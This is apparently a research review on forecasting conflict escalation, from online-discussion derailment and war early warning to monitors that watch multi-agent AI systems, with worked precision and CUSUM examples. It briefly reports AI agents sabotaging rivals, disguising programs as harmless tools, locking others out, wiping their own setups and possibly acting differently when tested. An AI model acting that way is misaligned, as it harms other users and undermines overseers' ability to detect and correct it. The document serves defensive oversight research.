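Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method used only the first comment and the first reply to predict whether a conversation would end in an attack. Direct questions and comments that began with "you" were more common before attacks, while greetings, thanks and cautious wording were more common in conversations that stayed civil. The method was tested on pairs of conversations in which exactly one ended in an attack, which made prediction easier. A simple statistical model using cues like these picked the right conversation in 61.6% of the pairs. Human volunteers, given the same task, were right on 72% of a sample of 100 pairs.

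Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT, the first program to update its forecast after every comment. They trained it to generate replies using a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, then trained it to forecast attacks in the labelled ones. CRAFT reads each new comment along with a running summary of the conversation, estimates the risk of an attack, and raises an alarm the first time its estimate crosses a threshold.

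In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) got better results with a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text. Training it on unfinished conversations gave earlier warnings but slightly reduced accuracy when the data was high-quality, and made the forecasts much worse when the data was noisy.

Earlier studies tested their models in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran 13 models through the same tests and extended the Reddit dataset to 19,578 conversations. Gemma 2, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model, was the most accurate on every dataset.

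| Model and test | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, Wikipedia, 2019 | 66.5% | 44.1% | 3 comments |
| CRAFT, Reddit, 2019 | 63.4% | 50.7% | 4 comments |
| CRAFT, larger Reddit set, 2025 | 62.8% | 55.5% | 4.7 comments |
| Gemma 2, Wikipedia, 2025 | 69.2% | 36.9% | 3.6 comments |
| Gemma 2, larger Reddit set, 2025 | 71.0% | 34.2% | 3.9 comments |

Lead time here is the number of comments between the alarm and the attack, averaged over the attacks that the model forecast correctly. It needs to be read alongside the false alarm rate, because a program that raised an alarm at the first comment of every conversation would have the longest possible lead time. In the 2019 Wikipedia test, over half of the warnings came at least three hours before the attack, and 39% came at least twelve hours before.

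Much of the models' skill seems to come from detecting how tense the conversation is now. When Tran and colleagues gave Gemma 2 only the latest comment, its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. One likely reason is that researchers train these models on conversations that stop just before the final comment, when any hostility is usually most visible, so the training data include few tense moments from the middle of conversations that later calmed down.

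Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is small by today's standards, so 71% may not be the best possible result. But a more capable model isn't necessarily a better forecaster. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan gave GPT-4o four worked examples and asked it to forecast whether Wikipedia discussions would lead to an attack. It predicted an attack in 73.6% of them, but only half actually led to one.

### Critical slowing down in arguments

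*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) also tests critical slowing down on these conversations. It treats the end of a civil discussion as a tipping point beyond which people stop trying to repair misunderstandings. The study tracked several measures over a moving window of five messages, including how much the two sides' vocabulary differed and how differently they seemed to feel about the words they shared.

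On Wikipedia, the variance of these two measures fell before both attacks and civil endings. It fell more before attacks, where the theory predicts a rise. Litchiowong suggests that the variance peaks before the tipping point and then collapses. Even if that is right, an observer waiting for the usual rise would have misread the signal. The autocorrelation of the difference in vocabulary did rise before attacks, as the theory predicts.

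The differences were too small for forecasting individual conversations. A model that used these signals along with toxicity and sentiment rated a conversation heading for an attack riskier than a civil one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On Reddit, only one of the four reported indicators differed significantly between the groups. Most conversations were also too short to analyse, since 73% of those on Reddit had fewer than ten messages. Conversations between AI agents can run much longer, so the method might work better on them.

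### Waiting for a possible recovery

Standard forecasters raise an alarm as soon as the estimated risk is high enough. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) argue that this treats two separate questions as one: how likely an attack is, and whether to raise the alarm now or wait for another comment.

In an experiment on how people forecast attacks, nine volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time. After each comment, they either predicted an attack or asked to see the next one. In their second round, they raised a false alarm in 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for Gemma 2 on the same sample. Their overall accuracy was similar to Gemma 2's because they also missed more attacks. The 15.6% represents only 7 of 45 judgements, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 29%.

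The volunteers seemed to recognise which tense moments would pass. The estimated risk fell after the next comment in 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of Gemma 2's. They weren't just waiting for stronger signs of trouble, because Gemma 2's estimate of the risk averaged 0.61 when they raised an alarm, lower than the 0.72 when the model raised its own.

Kim and colleagues built a recovery-aware alarm to imitate this. After each comment, it works as follows:

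1. Gemma 2 estimates the risk of an attack. If the risk is below the usual threshold, the program waits for the next comment.
2. If the risk is above the threshold, a second language model, trained on conversations from the same forum, writes ten possible next comments.
3. Gemma 2 estimates the risk again after each of these ten comments, as if somebody had posted it.
4. If the risk falls back below the threshold in at least eight of the ten cases, the program waits. Otherwise, it raises the alarm.
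5. If it waited, it starts again when the next real comment arrives.

In one conversation, a participant asked whether people "shouldn't be allowed to call DiCaprio creepy". The estimated risk rose to 0.65, high enough to trigger a standard alarm. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the program waited, and the discussion stayed civil. In another conversation, the program waited for the same reason. The next comment was calmer, but an attack came two comments later.

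The table compares the new rule with the standard one. The right-hand column shows the standard rule with a stricter threshold, which the researchers chose to give the same false alarm rate. The last row assumes that 1% of conversations end in an attack.

| | Standard alarm | Recovery-aware alarm | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 34.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Attacks caught | 76.1% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
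| Accuracy | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| Average lead time, in comments | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Precision if attacks are rare | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The recovery-aware alarm removes more than a fifth of the false alarms without reducing accuracy on the balanced data. A stricter threshold removes just as many and catches 66.8% of attacks, compared with 68.4% for the recovery-aware alarm. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of simulating replies, because the researchers chose the stricter threshold using the test data, which nobody could do in practice.

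The trade-off is still worthwhile when attacks are rare. In the example with 10,000 conversations, the program would raise about 750 fewer false alarms and miss 8 more attacks. False alarms matter to users. In an earlier trial that Kim and colleagues cite, 62% of users named them as a common problem. Even then, about 39 out of 40 warnings would be wrong.

On Wikipedia, the rule lowered the false alarm rate only from 36.7% to 35.3%, and a stricter threshold did better. Kim and colleagues explain that the Wikipedia set excludes conversations with hostile comments before the final one, so it contains few arguments that flare up and then recover. The rule is useful only where such recoveries are common.

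### Moving to a new community

Discussions on GitHub, where programmers report faults and propose changes to software, are probably closer to the work of AI agents. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) studied 198 GitHub threads that turned toxic. They found no earlier sign of trouble in 34 of them. In the 159 threads they kept for analysis, the median gap between the first sign and the first toxic comment was three comments. The gap lasted less than a day in 64% of these threads and more than a week in about a quarter. The early signs were mostly frustration and impatience, often about a tool that didn't work, and rarely insults.

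The forecaster has a language model summarise how the participants are treating each other, leaving out the technical content, and then estimate the risk from the summary alone. At its best threshold, it caught 137 of the 159 toxic threads and wrongly flagged 8 of the 207 harmless ones. The false alarm rate, about 4%, is far lower than on Reddit, but this test was easier in several ways.

Most of the toxic threads were ones that moderators had locked, whereas the harmless threads were ordinary discussions from the same projects. The program made only one forecast for each toxic thread, just before the first toxic comment, so it didn't have to decide when to raise an alarm. The test also left out the 34 sudden cases. If they had been included and the program had missed them all, it would have caught 71% of the toxic threads instead of 86%. On a separate set of GitHub threads, the F1 score,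 which combines precision with the share of toxic threads caught, fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

A forecaster trained in one community often does poorly in another. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, trained models on Wikipedia, Reddit or GitHub and tested them on the other two. They scored each model by its average precision across all possible alarm thresholds. On GitHub, where 23% of the test conversations turned toxic, random warnings would score 23%. A standard language model scored 57% when trained on GitHub and 42% when trained on Wikipedia.

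Training a model to recognise speech acts, such as criticising, requesting or apologising, recovered most of this loss. One such model scored 57% on GitHub after training only on Wikipedia. Speech acts seem to carry over between platforms better than specific wording does.

Alarm thresholds transferred worst. Models trained on GitHub ranked Reddit conversations by risk slightly better than chance, but with the threshold that suited GitHub, their warnings scored below random guessing on a measure that combines performance on hostile and civil conversations. Operators of a ready-made forecaster therefore need at least some examples from their own platform to set the threshold.

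### Forecasting war

Wars tend to build up over months, and newspapers report on the tension beforehand. *Early warning signals for war in the news* (Chadefaux, 2014) used counts of conflict-related news items in a large newspaper archive to make a weekly index of tension for each country. The number of these items rose sharply before the more than 200 wars that have begun since 1900. Using only information available at the time, Chadefaux could predict with up to 85% confidence that a war would begin within the next few months. The signal appeared more than a year before wars between states and about six months before civil wars.

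News reports show what people thought before anyone knew how events would turn out. They are less useful when a government hides its preparations or few journalists cover a country.

ViEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes new forecasts every month. The first version, which Håvard Hegre and colleagues described in 2019, gave the probability of violence in Africa for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Later versions forecast, for each month up to three years ahead, how many people will die in fighting that involves a government.

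The ViEWS team also runs forecasting competitions. In one, teams predicted how the number of deaths in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. The combined forecast of all the entries did better than the average entry. In the next competition, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, teams submitted probability distributions so that they could express a small risk of a very large war. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole distribution with the actual number of deaths. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast of a single number the score is the size of the error.

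An average of such scores can hide how well a system predicts new wars. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of an outbreak that would kill 100 people next month. A forecaster who always predicts zero deaths has an expected score of 1 (0.01 × 100). A forecaster who knows the exact risk and gives a 1% chance of 100 deaths has an expected score of 0.99 (0.01 × 0.99 × 100). Knowing the exact risk therefore improves the expected score by 0.01. In a country already at war, cutting the forecast error from 100 deaths to 50 improves the score by 50, which equals the total improvement from knowing the exact risk in 5,000 such peaceful countries.

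### The first outbreak

Past violence is a strong predictor of future violence because wars tend to continue or restart. Fighting leaves behind armed groups, weapons and new grievances, and whatever caused it often remains. Suppose 15 out of 100 countries have had recent violence and each has a 60% chance of more next year, while the other 85 each have a 1% chance. A forecaster who predicts violence only where it occurred recently will catch about 91% of next year's conflicts (9 out of an expected 9.85), with a precision of 60%, but will miss every outbreak in the other 85 countries.

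In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". It matters because a war is likely to be easier to prevent before any fighting has started. They used a program to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, then predicted the risk of conflict from how much coverage each topic received. In earlier work, they had looked at how coverage changed within each country over time, so that the model couldn't succeed just by learning which countries are usually violent. Changes in the news were especially useful when risk rose in previously peaceful countries. Some of the information came from topics associated with stability, which a count of conflict-related articles would leave out.

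Attacks in the Wikipedia dataset are especially hard to forecast because every comment before the attack had to be civil. The Reddit dataset doesn't have this restriction, so a program can get some of its forecasts right by noticing that people are already hostile. A system that monitors AI agents would ideally report its results for first clashes separately from those for continuing conflicts, because good results on the second could hide a complete failure on the first.

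### What carries over to AI agents

The recovery-aware alarm could work better for AI agents than for people. Kim and colleagues needed a language model to predict how a stranger would reply, but a developer can often run copies of the actual agents from a saved state and see what they do next. Copies of agents that use tools would need a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions do no real damage. The copies could still behave differently if they detected they were being tested.

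Waiting to intervene is riskier with agents than in an online discussion, where waiting too long results in a rude comment. An agent's next action might delete a database or lock the other agents out. A sensible rule would be to let the agent continue during the check only if its next action can be undone, and otherwise to hold the action until the check is complete.

A lead time of three or four comments often gives people several hours to respond, but agents can exchange that many messages in seconds. An automatic pause may then be the only intervention that is fast enough. This makes false alarms more harmful, because no person has checked the warning before the pause takes effect.

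Long runs also raise the false alarm rate. If a forecaster has an independent 8% chance of a false alarm at each message, it will raise at least one in 34% of harmless five-message conversations, about the rate on Reddit, and in 98% of harmless 50-message runs. In practice, forecasts for neighbouring messages resemble each other, so the rate would rise more slowly, but a threshold that works for short conversations will probably be too low for agents that work together all day.

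Agents may do harm without the wording that signals coming hostility between people. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, the agent Ash wiped its own email setup during a polite conversation, and the agents that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment disguised some of their programs as harmless tools. A forecaster that reads only messages would have little evidence in such cases. The results with speech acts suggest describing each step by its function, such as requesting, refusing, overwriting or revoking access. The same approach could then cover what agents write and do.

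The first conflict in a new group of agents is hard to predict because the group has no history of conflict to learn from. Operators can fill part of that gap by provoking first clashes between test copies of the agents and recording what came before each clash.

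## Monitors that watch AI agents while they run

Provoking test copies of the agents can show what comes before a first clash, but catching a clash in real use requires a program that monitors the agents as they work. What it can catch depends on what the logs contain.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read agents' messages, tool calls, and changes to shared resources such as files and accounts. If the logs are good enough, it can also work out which agent acted on which. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that existing methods record each agent's own activity in detail but record interactions between agents much less consistently. Fewer methods record what each agent has permission to do, which is a serious omission for detecting escalation because a lockout is a change of permissions.

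A monitor that reads only agents' messages can miss a lot. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while people kept telling them it wasn't real. This was a shared mistake, not a conflict, but agents can also provoke one another through files without exchanging a message.

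In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that runs outside the agents' own software. It reads the traffic between each agent and its language model and watches the operating system for programs starting and files opening. It then links actions to the model's responses by timing, which program started which, and matching details such as file names. The monitor slowed the agents' work by an average of 2.9%. In a team of six coding agents, it showed that some were delaying each other by locking the same files and retrying.

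### A pattern that no single log contains

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a settings file, and each needs a different value in it. Sorting their separate logs by time gives this record:

| Time | Agent | Entry in that agent's own log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A | Set port to 8080, test passed |
| 10:08 | B | Set port to 9090, test passed |
| 10:14 | A | Set port to 8080, test passed |
| 10:18 | B | Set port to 9090, test passed |
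| 10:20 | A | Set port to 8080, test passed |
| 10:21 | B | Set port to 9090, test passed |

Agent A's and agent B's logs each contain three successful edits. Only the combined record shows that each edit undoes the one before and that the time between edits has shrunk from eight minutes to one. An operator can use this pattern to decide which edits to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agents are in conflict, as the disputed Wikipedia reversals showed.

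*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that someone can split a harmful task among several agents so that only their combined record reveals it. An operator who controls only some of the agents can't assemble that record. Even within one company, the records may be kept separately. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of 45 customer-service agents in three groups, where a different team monitors each group with its own system. Every agent can look normal in its own group's system even when a problem spans all three groups.

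Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a persistent identity, so that logs can distinguish two copies of the same model. They also recommend building a graph of which agents interact. They caution that even complete logs may not identify a culprit, because harm can come from many actions that were each reasonable. This is less of a problem for monitoring escalation than for investigating it afterward, since breaking an escalating loop requires knowing which agents are in it but not which one started it.

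### Auditors trained on failed runs

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a multi-agent run one step at a time. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. The training data, AFTRAJ-2K, consists of about 2,300 runs on mathematics, coding and research tasks. Some runs failed naturally, and the researchers made others fail by inserting an error. In each failed run, they marked the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success.

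On runs not used in training, AgentForesight put its alarm on exactly the right step in 59.5% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, had rates of 54.0% and 43.2%, so the main benefit of the special training was fewer false alarms. The test set had only about 345 runs. If half of those were successful, 2.4% is only four false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 6%.

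AgentForesight tries to raise its alarm when an agent makes a mistake, not before. That leaves time to fix a miscalculated figure before other agents rely on it, but the alarm comes too late if the agent has deleted a database.

In *Dream2Discern*, much of the same team (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later built a monitor that forecasts whether a run will fail. They repeatedly made small changes to the model's internal weights that worsened its forecasts, then trained it to forecast correctly despite the changes. Dream2Discern classified 91.5% of the AFTRAJ-2K test runs correctly, compared with 77.1% for AgentForesight. But a threshold low enough to catch 95% of failures also flagged 32% of successful runs, or 39% with a smaller version of the model. In one coding task, an agent replaced a correct function for finding the median with one that found the maximum. Dream2Discern predicted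 failure at that step, two steps before a test failed.

Calling a language model to check every step is slow and expensive. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by converting each step into a short structured record of the action, the tool and the result. A small neural network keeps a running summary of these records and updates its estimate of the risk of failure. It learns only from whether past runs succeeded, so nobody has to label individual mistakes.

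PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failures across four sets of tasks, using a threshold meant to produce false alarms in 10% of successful runs. On average, its first warning came with 15% to 39% of the run remaining, compared with 3% to 12% for older methods. In one run, an agent trying to restore a phone's picture messaging kept repeating repairs without changing the network setting that was wrong. PrefixGuard warned at step 13 of 20.

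### Adding up small deviations

A new group of agents has no record of failures to learn from. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, therefore trains a monitor only on healthy runs. It predicts what each step should look like and measures how far the actual step differs. It then adds up these deviations with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

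Here zₜ measures how unusual step t is, in standard deviations, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset later trouble. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, which Dubey sets from the highest totals reached in healthy runs.

The same formula can track hostile acts. Suppose two agents normally commit two small hostile acts an hour, such as overwriting each other's files, with a standard deviation of 1. With κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, eight hours might look like this:

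| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile acts | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| z | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The alarm went off in hour 8. No hour had more than four hostile acts, so a rule that required five in one hour would not have detected the rise.

Dubey tested several versions of the monitor on 2,823 runs. In example runs with deliberately introduced faults, the alarm came one step after the fault. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the main version caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in a loop, but at most half of the cases where a tool had returned corrupted content.

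The monitor has to learn what is normal for each group of agents. When Dubey calibrated it on one language model and used it on another, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and could barely tell healthy runs from failed ones. Recalibrating it on the new model fixed most of the problem. But if the agents are already in a settled conflict when the monitor is recalibrated, it will learn that their hostility is normal.

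A cumulative sum (CUSUM) also takes time to grow. In AFTRAJ-2K, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the mistake. A CUSUM monitor with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms caught 4.8% of all failures, but 51% of the few that lasted at least nine more steps. The method is therefore much better suited to escalation that builds slowly than to a sudden lockout.

### The shape of the communication network

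Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, look for warnings in who communicates with whom. They use Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which measures how much two agents' contacts overlap:

curvature = 1 − W/d

The distance d is the number of links between the two agents, which is 1 if they communicate directly. W is the average number of links that one agent's contacts would have to move to match the other's.

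Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, all write to one another equally. A's contacts are B, C and D, and B's are A, C and D. Two of the three already match and the third has to move one link, so W = 1/3 and the curvature between A and B is 2/3. Now suppose that the link between A and B is the only connection between two teams, and that A and B each also write to two teammates. To match B's contacts, two of A's have to move one link and the third has to move three, so W = 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3.

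High positive curvature can mean that agents are repeating the same information to each other in a closed circle. Negative curvature marks a bridge, a link whose loss could split the group. Since healthy teams also have both, the monitor learns how curvature and message content normally change together, and raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern.

Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on about 4,000 simulated runs with 12 to 15 agents each. In runs with an attack, it warned an average of 10.2 rounds before the first openly harmful message, compared with 5.8 rounds for a text-only monitor. Curvature alone produced false alarms in 32% of healthy exchanges between closely connected agents, while the combined method produced them in 7%.

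These lead times probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers designed the attacks to contain nothing openly harmful at first, which put the text monitor at a disadvantage. They also report a lead of 3.4 rounds for failures without an attack, but it is unclear what this figure measures, because they define lead time as the interval before the first openly harmful message and say those runs contained none.

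The idea could still apply to conflict. If agents split into camps and stop writing to their rivals, curvature should rise within each camp and fall on the remaining links between the camps. Nobody appears to have tested this on agents that retaliate against one another.

### Warnings that lead to no repair

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced what went wrong in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs. None of the responses fully removed the fault, and only four removed part of it.

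There was often time to act, because the typical fault entered 18% of the way through a run and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run's length. A common response was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop returned in a different form. Similarly, cutting the price of the fly book on Amazon left the pricing rules unchanged, and the price began to climb again.

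The study found no successful repairs partly because of how the researchers chose the runs. A run in which agents noticed and removed a fault would probably have succeeded, which would have excluded it from the sample. The study therefore shows that detection can be useless, but not how often it is. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers report no human check of its reliability. However, its estimate of where each fault began was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had one.

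### Task failure is not conflict

The main problem with using these monitors to detect escalation is that researchers have trained and tested them mostly on whether agents complete their tasks. In Anthropic's experiment with the shared machine, at least two of the three agents were bound to fail at their tasks, whether the agents fought or made peace. An agent that locked out its rivals and finished its task would count as a success. Even a monitor that predicted task failure perfectly could therefore flag a truce and miss a lockout.

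In PrefixGuard's tests, 21 of the 265 customer-service runs that the benchmark scored as successful broke a rule about how the agent should use its tools. PrefixGuard follows one agent's actions and the responses it gets, which doesn't reveal who is retaliating against whom. In the study of 95 failures, no run changed a shared or outside system, although agents are most likely to collide in shared systems.

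Tests on unsafe behaviour come closer to detecting escalation. Dubey tried the CUSUM monitor on ATBench, a set of runs labelled safe or unsafe. It caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more power than it should have, but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information. The 51% figure is mildly encouraging, because a lockout is also a misuse of power. Dream2Discern classified about 90% of runs correctly on StepShield, another safety benchmark, but a threshold that caught 95% of the unsafe runs also flagged at least 42% of the safe ones. Neither result shows whether a monitor can distinguish a single bad act from the start of a retaliation loop.

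### What an escalation monitor would record

The models, experiments and field records suggest five measures that together cover more than hostility. No study described so far has tested them together as a warning system.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reprisals per hostile act | For each pair of agents, divide reprisals by the acts that could have provoked them | Agents that disguise their acts; routine work that looks like retaliation |
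| Rising severity | Compare the severity of each reply with that of the act it answers | A sudden jump after a quiet period |
| Recovery time after a clash | Measure how long the pair's total hostility takes to return to its usual level | Silence because one agent has locked the other out |
| Narrowing communication | Track how many other agents each agent still exchanges messages with, and the curvature of the links | A normal division of work into teams |
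| Irreversible actions attempted | Count attempts to delete data without a backup, cancel access or disable logging, including blocked ones | Legitimate maintenance |

A monitor needs to calculate the number of reprisals per hostile act separately for each direction. If 40 hostile acts by A draw 30 reprisals from B, and 30 hostile acts by B draw 36 from A, the ratios are 0.75 and 1.2. Their product, the loop gain, is 0.9, but with so few acts the true gain could easily be above 1.

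To measure severity, the operator needs to set a scale in advance. Overwriting a file might score 1, stopping another agent's program 3, and cancelling that agent's access 10. The numbers are partly arbitrary, but the operator can check whether changing the scale changes the warnings much. Measures of norm erosion, such as the share of violations that lead to a sanction, would cover conflicts in which no two agents are fighting each other.

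Attempts at irreversible actions should be treated differently from the other four measures, because a single one can make the escalation impossible to undo. The monitor should check each attempt before it takes effect, even if the agents have shown no earlier signs of escalation. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible ones.

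A reversible change can also become irreversible during a run, as backups expire or other agents build on it. LaPosta, in *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI*, proposes treating repeated reversals and rework around agents' tasks as an early warning of poor oversight, and measuring how long it takes to reverse a decision. The proposal is for human organisations and reports no test results, but measuring the time needed to undo a change would be useful here too. If that time keeps growing, the change is probably getting closer to being irreversible.

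### How many warnings would be right

Even a good monitor will mostly be wrong if escalation is rare. Let π be the share of runs that escalate, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false alarm rate. Then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In the example of 10,000 interactions, 1% of which escalate, a monitor that catches 90% of the escalations with a 5% false alarm rate gives 585 warnings. Only 90 of them are correct, a precision of 15%. For half of its warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

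The next table applies the same calculation to the published monitors, on the generous assumption that they detect escalation as well as they detect task failure.

| Monitor | Share caught | False alarm rate | Right warnings | Wrong warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 59.5% | 2.4% | 60 | 238 | 20% |
| PrefixGuard, best tasks | 93% | 10% | 93 | 990 | 9% |
| PrefixGuard, worst tasks | 56% | 10% | 56 | 990 | 5% |
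| Dream2Discern | 95% | 32% | 95 | 3,168 | 3% |
| CUSUM on AFTRAJ-2K | 4.8% | 5% | 5 | 495 | 1% |

The figure for AgentForesight counts only alarms on exactly the right step, so AgentForesight may catch more failures than the figure shows. Its precision could be anywhere from 50% to 9%, because its actual rate of false alarms could be anywhere from 0.6% to 6%. The result in the last row is no better than picking runs at random, since 1% of all runs escalate.

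A second check can remove many of the false warnings, much as the recovery-aware alarm does for online arguments. In Dubey's tests, a language model used as a judge caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. If such a judge reviewed the 585 warnings and its errors were independent of the monitor's, about 49 correct warnings and 26 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 15% to about 66%, but the system would miss half of all escalations. An operator might respond to the first warning with a mild, automatic action and reserve drastic actions for warnings that pass the second check.

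Choosing which runs to watch can help as much as improving the monitor. Suppose an operator uses the original monitor, with its 5% false alarm rate, only on runs where agents share a resource and have incompatible instructions. If 20% of those runs escalate, the monitor would give 1,800 correct warnings and 400 false ones over 10,000 runs, a precision of 82%.

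## Where an escalation can be interrupted, and what the trials show

An operator who knows which agents share a resource and have incompatible instructions can intervene before those agents interact, when intervening is easiest and doesn't depend on an alarm. An operator who intervenes later has less time and tends to need more drastic measures.

The table lists the main measures in the order an operator could use them. Researchers have tested only some of them, and rarely on AI agents in conflict.

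| Measure | Warning time needed | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing commands through an arbiter | None | Harmless commands are delayed | Simulation with AI agents |
| Agent IDs and incident reports | None for IDs | An innocent agent comes under suspicion | Proposal |
| Warning the participants | Before the next message | Small, but people start to ignore warnings | Small randomised trial with people |
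| Alerting a moderator | Minutes to hours | Wasted attention, or an unwelcome intervention | Interviews |
| Automatic pause or rate limit | Seconds | Useful work stops or slows | Stock markets and simulations |
| Policing by a third party | Time to reach the fight | Interference in a harmless dispute | Experiment with monkeys |
| Human approval | None, if the action waits | Delay | Proposal for groups of agents |
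| Restoring a backup | None, if old enough backups exist | Loss of recent work | Working technology, untested on conflicts |
| Removing permissions from all sides | Before the next irreversible act | Everyone's work stops | Proposal |

### Before the agents meet

Telling agents about each other takes almost no effort. In Anthropic's experiment on a shared machine, agents often stopped fighting once they worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions. Telling them this at the start might have prevented some of the sabotage, but a fair test would need to inform a randomly chosen half of the groups. The information could also make conflict more likely, because an agent that knows it has rivals can attack first, as GPT-5 often did in Chupilkin's game.

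Another option is to give each shared resource an owner, the only agent that can change it, and have other agents send their requests to the owner. Reid and colleagues point out a weakness known as the confused deputy, in which an agent with permission carries out a request from an agent without it. Language models are prone to this because they tend to trust what other agents send them. The owner therefore has to check that someone with authority approved each request, since accepting every request would give no protection.

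With a common arbiter, agents send their commands to the arbiter, and only the settled command takes effect. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, tested this on a simulated power grid. Two agents built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet shared control of two diesel generators and two batteries. One tried to minimise costs, while the other tried to save fuel and keep the batteries charged. In the hour chosen for the test, they wanted opposite things:

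| | Diesel output | Battery output |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent's first demand | 0.6 MW | 0.34 MW |
| Resilience agent's first demand | 0 | −0.34 MW (charging) |
| Midpoint | 0.3 MW | 0 |

The researchers compared direct negotiation, a mediator agent and a fixed formula. The formula starts from the midpoint, and each agent then makes a new demand. The next compromise is a weighted average of these demands, in which each agent's weight is

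w = (distance from its first demand to the last compromise) / (distance from its current demand to the last compromise)

Suppose the cost agent lowers its diesel demand to 0.3 MW but keeps its battery demand, while the resilience agent changes neither of its demands. The cost agent is now about three quarters as far from the midpoint as before, so its weight rises from 1 to 1.33. The new compromise is about 0.17 MW of diesel and 0.05 MW from the batteries, so the resilience agent gains on diesel and the cost agent on the batteries.

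If the cost agent had moved straight towards the midpoint on everything, its extra weight would have cancelled its concession and left the compromise unchanged. The formula therefore rewards agents for conceding on what matters less to them.

The next table shows average results over 20 trials of each method, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome for that agent and 0 the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
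|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the first demands | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |

All three methods did better than splitting the difference. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer, but less efficient. The average gaps between the agents are 0.07, 0.12 and 0.07, which don't show the gain in fairness, so it must come from the individual trials.

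In one trial with the formula, the resilience agent almost stopped conceding, and the two agents had not agreed after ten rounds. The rules then made the formula's last compromise the final answer. This default probably matters more for preventing escalation than the quality of the compromise does, because it keeps a deadlock from turning into a fight over the controls.

The study had no comparison group without an arbiter, and it didn't test whether agents would try to get around one. All trials used the same hour. An agent could exploit the formula by opening with an exaggerated demand, which shifts the midpoint and earns extra weight when the agent backs down. There is time for several rounds of negotiation when setting an hourly power schedule, but not in a system that has to respond within a second.

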